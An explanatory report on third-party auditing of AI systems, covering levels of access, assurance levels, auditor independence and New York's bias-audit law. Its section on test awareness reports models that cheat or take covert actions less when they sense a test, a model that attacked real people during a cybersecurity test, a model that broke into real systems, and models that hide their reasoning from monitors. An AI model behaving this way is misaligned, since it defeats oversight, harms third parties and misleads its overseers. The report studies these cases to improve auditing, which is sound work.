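Casper and colleagues use flattery to illustrate what internal access could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare many answers and report finding no difference. With white-box access, the auditor could train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier did no better than chance, the model would probably lack the information it needs to tailor its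 answers this way. That would be stronger evidence, though a better classifier might still succeed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

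How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they want to support. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only black-box access to show that commercial software failed on darker-skinned women, but they would have needed more to explain why. Showing that a system is safe takes much more access than showing that it has a fault.

Casper and colleagues base their case for deeper access on many separate studies of testing techniques. They don't compare two audits of the same system at different levels of access, so they can't say how many more faults the deeper audit would find. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers and has an interest in getting more access. Outsiders can also get some of the benefit of deeper access without the developer's permission. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing prompts on an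 open model, where they had full access, and then trying them on the closed models.

### Can a company open up without leaking its secrets?

A thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without any safeguards. Developers also have trade secrets, and an auditor may work for several competitors. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because source code is of little use for predicting how a trained neural network will behave. But the most useful white-box methods work on the model's weights and internal activity, so Google's argument about source code doesn't apply to them.

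Secure remote access lets auditors run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests freely on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real model. It is hard to decide which results are safe to send back. A small subset of the weights probably reveals little, but some other internal measurements could let a recipient reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

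On-site review avoids much of this because the auditors work inside the company's own secure facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site review costs more, however. Brundage and colleagues add that a secure testing environment should also stop the company from watching the tests, because it could otherwise prepare its next model for them.

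AI auditors could limit who learns confidential information by using a "clean team", as companies do in mergers. In a merger, this team reads the other side's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also divide the work so that nobody sees everything. But safe components can combine into an unsafe system, so someone has to see enough of the whole to notice the danger.

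The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to test software that uses protected areas of Nvidia chips to shield both the company's model and the auditor's tests. As of January 2026, they had tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Casper and colleagues point out that developers constantly recruit from one another, so departing employees may spread more secrets than auditors would. That is probably true, but auditors would still add to the existing risk.

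### The four AI Assurance Levels

At each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL) that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors see more, stay longer and take less on trust.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor examines one system, usually for a few weeks. They can query several versions of it, read its reasoning text, see the probabilities it assigns to words, and switch off the classifiers that block some requests. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although under Casper and colleagues' definition, seeing the probabilities makes it grey-box. The company also supplies an organisation chart, written statements about training and a few internal documents, and the auditor interviews key staff.

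An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so they would miss an undisclosed model or a procedure that staff ignore. Their conclusion should be limited accordingly. In an example from the paper, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in a three-week evaluation through the programming interface, that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

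**AAL-2** provides moderate assurance. The audit takes at least several months and covers the company's practices and one or more systems. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, and records of past incidents and computing use. They also interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's evaluations, and check that the model under audit is the one the public uses.

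An auditor with this access can catch carelessness, cherry-picked results and departures from policy in the areas they examine. They still have to assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model and may examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring tracks changes between inspections. The auditor also accounts for the company's computing power. Training a large model takes so much of it that a secret training run should leave a gap between what the company's chips could have done and what its records show. This assurance still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors, could still succeed.

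At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that a well-funded company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues model this level on arms-control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need similar audits to verify an agreement on AI safety. The auditors take little on trust except that there is no undiscovered evasion technique or cryptographic flaw.

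| Level | Estimated cost | When Brundage and colleagues expected it to be feasible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

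They describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The levels are also a matter of judgement. Nobody has audited the same company at two levels to see what the cheaper audit missed, so the confidence in each description is expert opinion, not a measured error rate.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice, recommended it as the minimum for all advanced AI, and proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Parts of AAL-2 are now in practice. METR, for example, has read Anthropic's unredacted reports and questioned the company about them in detail. But no one appears to have publicly claimed that an audit meets all of AAL-2. In May 2026 Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, still asked companies to give outside evaluators the model's raw reasoning, permission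 to retrain it and access to its internal activity. There is little sign that AAL-3 or AAL-4 has become feasible.

An episode from the summer of 2026 illustrates how moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 could help. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet, and reported three incidents in which it had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when the company then began assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

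The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic had to gather its records for an outsider. An AAL-1 auditor who accepted the first search would have repeated a false statement that the company believed.

### When the model recognises the test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the system behaves differently when it is being tested, as recent models sometimes do.

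Apollo Research describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions. When the experimenters deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment because it involves editing the model's reasoning.

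Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and in its internal activity but not its written reasoning 6.5% of the time. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it, but it still worries auditors.

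Suppose a model detects that it is being tested in 960 of 1,000 tests and never misbehaves in those 960. In the other 40, it misbehaves 20 times. The auditor reports a misbehaviour rate of 2%, but the rate when the model doesn't detect a test is 50%. With only the 1,000 outputs, the auditor can't distinguish this model from one that misbehaves 2% of the time whether or not it detects a test. More tests of the same kind would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

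The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, in one direction if the explanation was correct and in the other if it was wrong. Some models had apparently inferred the wrong purpose and behaved accordingly. An outsider could not have made this comparison without records of real use, which is another reason to want more than black-box access.

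A single line in the prompt had a larger effect in a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when peralice began the prompt by saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

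Developers now measure test awareness but say less about its effect. Anthropic judged from the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% or less for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without such estimates, readers know that the results are distorted but can't correct for it.

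Auditors sometimes can't reach a conclusion. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw so much test awareness that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR raised the same concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the model.

With white-box access, auditors can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tool whenever a company uses it internally. The method is promising but imperfect, since suppressing this activity may also change something else that affects behaviour.

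Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model thinks its situation is simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the rate of bad behaviour in a test may differ from the rate in real use.

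AISI's December 2026 findings mean that the same access may give auditors less confidence over time. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight, including audits before release, could get harder. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's own tests showed many of the properties that make models easy to oversee were weakening, some faster than expected.

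One of those properties is that models write down how they solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An AAL-1 auditor who reads a model's reasoning today may therefore see less of it than one did a year ago, and readers could not tell this from an audit report that gives only the level.

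### Testers with no agreement at all

Most people who test AI systems have no contract with the developer, only an ordinary account under the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms prohibited outside testing for most of the more sensitive kinds of flaw. A ban on requests for hateful text, for instance, makes sense for most users, but it also applies to someone checking whether the system will produce such text. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

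Account suspensions hinder research on chatbots more than research on older technology. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public. A chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked, so a tester who loses their account can no longer study the system. Some testers also fear being sued.

Longpre and coauthors based their account of the effects on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. Some researchers chose tamer subjects, delayed their work until someone else had gone first, or shared findings only with personal contacts. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a group that wanted the protection for its own work, so it doesn't show how much research the rules prevented. It does suggest that outsiders' publications underrepresent the most offensive and dangerous failures, because testers have the most reason to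 avoid them.

Several companies run access programmes for researchers. Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute for independent research access, because the company picks the researchers and may favour people who share its views. They report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in, while people without connections might never get a reply.

One proposal would give good-faith testers two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. Testers need both, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone whose account has been suspended.

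Any malicious user could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or give suspended testers a transparent way to appeal. The first option would suit academics, but a schoolteacher who notices a cultural error probably has no university to vouch for them. Anyone could appeal, but only after the company has interrupted their work.

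US law gives partial protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice issued guidelines saying that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The guidelines don't stop a company from suing a tester or closing an account. They also define the research as looking for security flaws, a definition that doesn't clearly cover testing a chatbot for racism or bad medical advice. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection to cover any search for behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids.

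General protection still seems to have been missing nearly two years later, in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues listed safe harbours among the things governments and developers needed to create. They want a narrower version, which would protect good-faith research and audits only if the auditor follows established best practice. Victims could still hold someone responsible if the testing caused harm. A professional auditor could meet the best-practice condition fairly easily. Lay testers might not know about it, so they would need either simple rules or an organiser who gets the company's permission in advance, as the DEF CON organisers did.

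## What makes an auditor independent and an audit report believable?

Even an auditor with full access can write a misleading report, and a company can misuse an honest one. Critics raised both concerns about HireVue, whose software scored job candidates on recorded video answers and games. After researchers criticized its use of facial analysis in 2019, HireVue commissioned outside evaluations, partly to build trust, according to its chief executive Kevin Parker in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

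### How HireVue used its audit

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the author Cathy O'Neil, to audit its assessments. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA added that the audit was not comprehensive and covered only ready-made tests for early-career candidates, a use not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. ORCAA took HireVue's word that the company had made the fixes it reported.

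HireVue (2021) quoted the audit's favourable conclusion in a press release, called the audited use "representative" and left out the reservations. Several news outlets accused it of misdescribing the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, that this use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took, and that the report was public. But according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, HireVue had put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

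ORCAA did not examine the software's code or training data. Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted ORCAA's access, so the auditor's choice of method may explain this gap. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

Brookings compares this audit with the one Northeastern University researchers did for pymetrics. Calling the pymetrics work a "third-party audit" drew an open letter of protest. The comparison helps to separate seven conditions for a believable audit, because each audit met some and failed others.

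| Condition | Reason for it | HireVue | pymetrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent money | An auditor who needs the client's fees has a reason to be lenient | Paid a firm that depends on such fees | Gave a grant before the results were known |
| Independent selection | A company can pick a lenient auditor or an easy target | Hired the auditor and helped choose the use | Hired the auditors, who examined seven models, some chosen at random |
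| Independent publication | A company can hide or distort the findings | Controlled access to the report | Let the auditors publish |
| Competence | Auditors miss faults they don't understand | Specialist firm, but not in data security | University researchers |
| A standard | Without one, no result counts as a failure | The four-fifths rule, but no fixed test for other concerns | A legal test for discrimination |
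| A report others can check | Readers can't otherwise tell good work from bad | No independent analysis of data or models | Published method, but no bias figures for finished models |
| A consequence for bad auditing | Careless auditors can otherwise keep working | Mainly loss of reputation | Mainly loss of reputation |

Brookings points out that the more thorough audit came from academics with other income. Two audits are too few to show that money was the reason, but other industries provide better evidence.

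### What happens when the company pays?

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. A strict audit could therefore have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. The firm was also auditing work it had helped design.

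In 2002 the US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act limited the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them. But companies kept the right to choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it did not.

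The reforms fixed part of the conflict of interest. PCAOB inspectors have since repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking, and Brookings considers the board's effect on the market uncertain. Ernst & Young also missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at Wirecard. Wirecard was German, so the case is weak evidence about the American reforms, but it shows that a large, experienced firm can miss a huge fraud at a client that pays it.

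The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state already required auditors to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But the plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than it cost to take the pollution readings properly, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

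The researchers assigned half of the plants at random to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

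Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. An AI auditor's error rates would be fairly easy to recheck if the developer kept the tested version of the model, but a judgement about whether a company's safety argument holds would be much harder. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second reviewer on such questions, they might learn to guess the reviewer's opinion.

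### Who else could pay?

Charities and AI companies now provide most of the money for outside assessments of advanced AI. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* considers charitable funding too small and unpredictable, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies would no longer pay their own auditors directly, but if they also controlled the fund, they could still favour lenient auditors together.

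| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies pay into a common fund | No auditor depends on one client's fee | Contributors may control who gets the money |
| A regulator assigns auditors and pays them from a levy | A company can't replace a strict auditor | The regulator needs legal powers and enough knowledge to choose well |
| Insurers hire auditors | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Many harms never lead to an insurance claim |
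| Public bodies do the audits | They have no client to please | They pay less than AI companies and may face political pressure |

Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers or regulators pay for audits, but they don't recommend a particular way of paying because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They expect insurance to help mainly with losses from the use of AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing more advanced models. An insurer would have little reason to pay for an audit of something like a picture that misrepresents Hawaiian children, since hardly anyone could claim money for it.

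Public bodies can also become dependent on the companies they oversee. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

Assignment by a regulator has the most direct experimental support of these arrangements, though only from one industry. Even an auditor with neutral funding may soften a criticism to secure access to the next model, because AI companies mostly give auditors access voluntarily.

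Strict conditions can also deter clients. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company couldn't fix and could no longer claim not to know about. A company that can refuse an audit may refuse an independent one, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory. Of the 152 people surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 95% supported compulsory audits, at least for high-stakes systems. Most of them were researchers, advocates or auditors, and few were regulators.

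### Who controls what the public reads?

Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. Brundage and colleagues would still allow corrections of fact, with the company's objections on record. That seems better for complex systems, which an auditor can easily misunderstand.

They also suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. Under such a rule, ORCAA could have objected to the word "representative" before HireVue issued its press release.

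Most auditors publish very little. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, asked 43 auditors for links to their work. Seven provided documentation of their methods and four provided results. Several cited confidentiality agreements. The researchers also asked people to name the best auditors, and everyone named more than once had published at least one audit. Publishing may have earned them trust or just made them better known.

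### Competent auditors and agreed standards

Expertise and independence can conflict because many people who understand advanced AI have worked for its developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and require other team members to disclose theirs. People who have recently left the company could still help with narrow technical tasks.

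It's also hard for a specialist auditor to avoid depending on one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it pays 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. To keep every client below 15%, a firm would need at least seven clients. Few companies build the most advanced AI, so Brundage and colleagues think the threshold may have to be higher, or auditors may need other kinds of work.

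In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods, and publication. In a statement of its principles, SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, explains how it applies the standard:

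- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and tells readers if its access was inadequate.
- It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding.
- Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but not unfavourable findings. It tells readers whether any removals affect its conclusions.
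- It keeps some test questions secret from everyone outside the organisation. If a model does much worse on these than on the others, its developer may have trained it on the others.

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. These are SecureBio's own descriptions of its conduct, and evaluators helped write the standard they follow. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, is a founding member of the forum, so the praise for AEF-1 from Brundage and colleagues is not entirely disinterested.

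Industry guidance is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's own, to be used "where appropriate", so a company could decide that it doesn't need one. Governments have begun to issue guidance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026. Canada is a member, and its AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible, so that readers can judge a test's limits and other evaluators can repeat it. As UK AISI notes in its summary, the Canadian institute makes an exception for sensitive details, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons.

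This guidance mainly covers how evaluators should work, but an audit also needs a standard for the system to meet, such as a maximum error rate. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports Chowdhury's criticism that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outside auditor solves only part of that problem if the company still sets the pass mark.

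Experts disagree about how exact a legal standard should be. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 47% wanted regulation to define what an audit includes, while 53% preferred general standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company, feared that a vague requirement would attract dishonest firms selling easy audits. O'Neil feared that a fixed definition would be too narrow. Brookings suggests that the work O'Neil's firm did for HireVue might have counted as a case study instead of an audit under a strict definition.

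### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Inspectors could give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusions. Many of the body's board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to stop either industry from taking it over. Several governments would share the power to appoint and remove members, so that no single government could control it.

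People in the field have shown little enthusiasm for parts of this idea. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to rank 13 possible reforms, a central body to oversee AI systems, accreditation of auditors and certification of AI systems ranked lowest. About 73% preferred to divide oversight among agencies that each specialize in one sector, such as health or employment. The low ranks don't mean that respondents opposed these reforms, and a body that oversees AI systems is different from one that oversees auditors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended formal evaluation of auditors and, potentially, accreditation.

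The experience in Gujarat supports both the critics of accreditation and the case for inspections. Certified auditors there filed false reports for years even though they could lose their certification. They reported more truthfully under a system in which somebody rechecked their readings. An AI oversight body that only examined qualifications would probably achieve little.

Liability is another possible consequence of bad auditing. Investors can sue a financial auditor whose negligence enabled a fraud, but Brookings found no comparable liability for auditors of algorithms unless a contract created it. Reputation is also a weaker threat in AI because failures can be harder to notice. A bankruptcy soon after a clean audit exposes the auditor's mistake, whereas a biased hiring tool may reject people for years without anyone finding out. However, auditors are usually much smaller than the companies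 they audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that heavy liability could make them refuse to audit the most dangerous systems.

### Audit cards

*Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, proposes a short record of the circumstances of an evaluation, similar to a model card. For each of the record's six features, the writer should justify the choices made and state any assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outsiders. They gave each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information.

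| Feature | What to report | Reports with nothing on it (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor identity | Expertise, experience and background | 8 |
| Scope | Version, purpose, exclusions, and when the findings expire | 0 |
| Method | Tests used and how to interpret the scores | 0 |
| Access and resources | Type of access, time, money and computing power | 13 |
| Integrity | How the auditor was chosen and paid, contracts and conflicts of interest | 17 |
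| Review and communication | Independent checks, summary, definitions, contact for corrections | 2 |

No report got full marks for access or integrity. The three that gave any information on integrity mostly described contracts with people who took the same tests as the model for comparison, and gave little information about the evaluators. Only six reports described any kind of review, and the result for review looks better than it is, probably because a report could score by including a summary or definitions. None stated what would make its findings out of date.

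The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get a 2 for explaining that nobody had reviewed it. Existing rules don't help much either. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, of which eight called for disclosure about integrity and only two for disclosure about access.

Here is a card for an invented audit of RentGuide, an imaginary chatbot that answers tenants' questions about eviction.

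| Feature | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Auditor identity | A university law clinic: two bilingual housing lawyers and a statistician. None has worked for the developer. None has faced eviction, so eight tenants who have done so reviewed the questions. |
| Scope | RentGuide 2.1, eviction questions in English and Spanish, one city, March 2026. Excludes repairs and voice calls. Expires after six months or when the model or its legal database changes. |
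| Method | 200 questions sampled from a tenants' helpline, each asked in both languages. The clinic set a limit of 10% wrong answers before testing. It assumes that helpline callers ask the same things as chatbot users. |
| Access and resources | Black-box access for three weeks. No training data or real conversations. |
| Integrity | A city fund chose the clinic by open competition and paid $40,000 in advance. The developer could correct facts and request removal of trade secrets. It requested none. |
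| Review and communication | A second clinic marked 50 of the answers again and agreed on 48. The questions, answers and marks are public. Readers can report errors by email. |
| Result | English: 16 wrong (8%, 95% interval 4–12%), within the limit. Spanish: 36 wrong (18%, interval 13–23%), over the limit. |

This card shows that the failure in Spanish is more certain than the pass in English. The clinics disagreed on 4% of the answers that both had marked. If the first clinic had been too harsh on 4% of all the Spanish answers, the error rate would still be 14%, which is over the limit. If it had been too lenient on 4% of the English answers, the rate would be 12%, which is also over the limit. The card also shows that the developer can't use the result to advertise RentGuide 2.2.

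Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest auditor could lie in every entry. But a false statement about payment is easier to expose or punish than saying nothing about it. Small auditors may struggle with the extra paperwork, though most entries take only a few minutes for someone who planned the audit properly.

### Can readers trust lay testers?

People without technical training rarely control a whole exercise, so a reader needs to know who recruited them, who set the task, who judged the results and who could publish them. An exercise can do well on one of these and badly on another. In Singapore's first challenge, testers helped choose which types of bias to look for, but the government agency that ran it appointed the judges. The Allen Institute for AI let hackers choose how to attack its model card, but its own staff helped decide which attacks counted. The report on the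 CAMLIS exercise never came out.

The Twitter users who tested the picture-cropping software recruited themselves, chose their own tests, judged the results and published them, so no company could have suppressed their findings by withholding a report. Their independence made their evidence of a fault credible, but that evidence couldn't show how common the fault was.

Paid testers who hope to be invited back may be lenient, and those who earn a prize for each accepted fault have a reason to exaggerate. Paying testers a flat fee for their time avoids both problems if the company can't decide whom to invite back.

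A report should also give evidence of lay testers' competence by stating their relevant knowledge or experience, such as speaking the language or having applied for jobs through the system. An audit card has a place for this under auditor identity, but only three of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read gave evaluators' backgrounds.

### Do affected people make an audit fairer or more accurate?

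Of the 46 auditors who answered the question in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 19 (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two provided documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality may partly explain the gap. One internal auditor was sceptical, having seen many workshops with "lots of sticky notes" but never a resulting change to a model, its code or its data.

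Affected people can make an audit more legitimate as well as more accurate. An audit is more legitimate when the people who live with a system have a fair say in what counts as acceptable. An audit can have either quality without the other. A panel of tenants might approve a chatbot's friendly but legally wrong answers, and auditors might measure a system's errors correctly while ignoring applicants who think no software should score their faces.

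The HireVue audit probably gained some accuracy this way. ORCAA interviewed organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, among others, and some interviewees worried that the format would put certain people at a disadvantage. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, usually because they contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this share differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know".

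HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score short answers too, after checking that its training data contained enough of them. That closed the gap in how often candidates from different groups went to a human reviewer, but it doesn't show that the candidates got fairer scores, because the algorithm might mark a short answer lower than a person would. ORCAA did not test the change independently. Its report doesn't mention anyone asking the candidates' representatives whether they would have preferred a human reviewer, so the consultation improved the audit's accuracy more than its legitimacy.

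## What has happened where governments required or requested audits?

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since studied the resulting audits, and the state's Comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform, has examined the city's enforcement. The European Union has required audits of large online platforms for several years but has much less experience with outside testing of AI models. Under the newest American measures, companies are mostly asked to describe or arrange outside checks themselves.

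### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They may use a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, then divides each rate by the highest one to get that group's impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, exactly the limit in the four-fifths rule.

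Auditors have to calculate impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) shows why the combinations matter with an invented example of a résumé-screening tool. Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.979 and Native Americans have a ratio of 0.85, but Native American women fall below 0.8.

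| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 applicants. It would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more Native American woman. The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they could omit the only ratio below 0.8 in this example. They would still have to explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, which readers could use to calculate the ratio.

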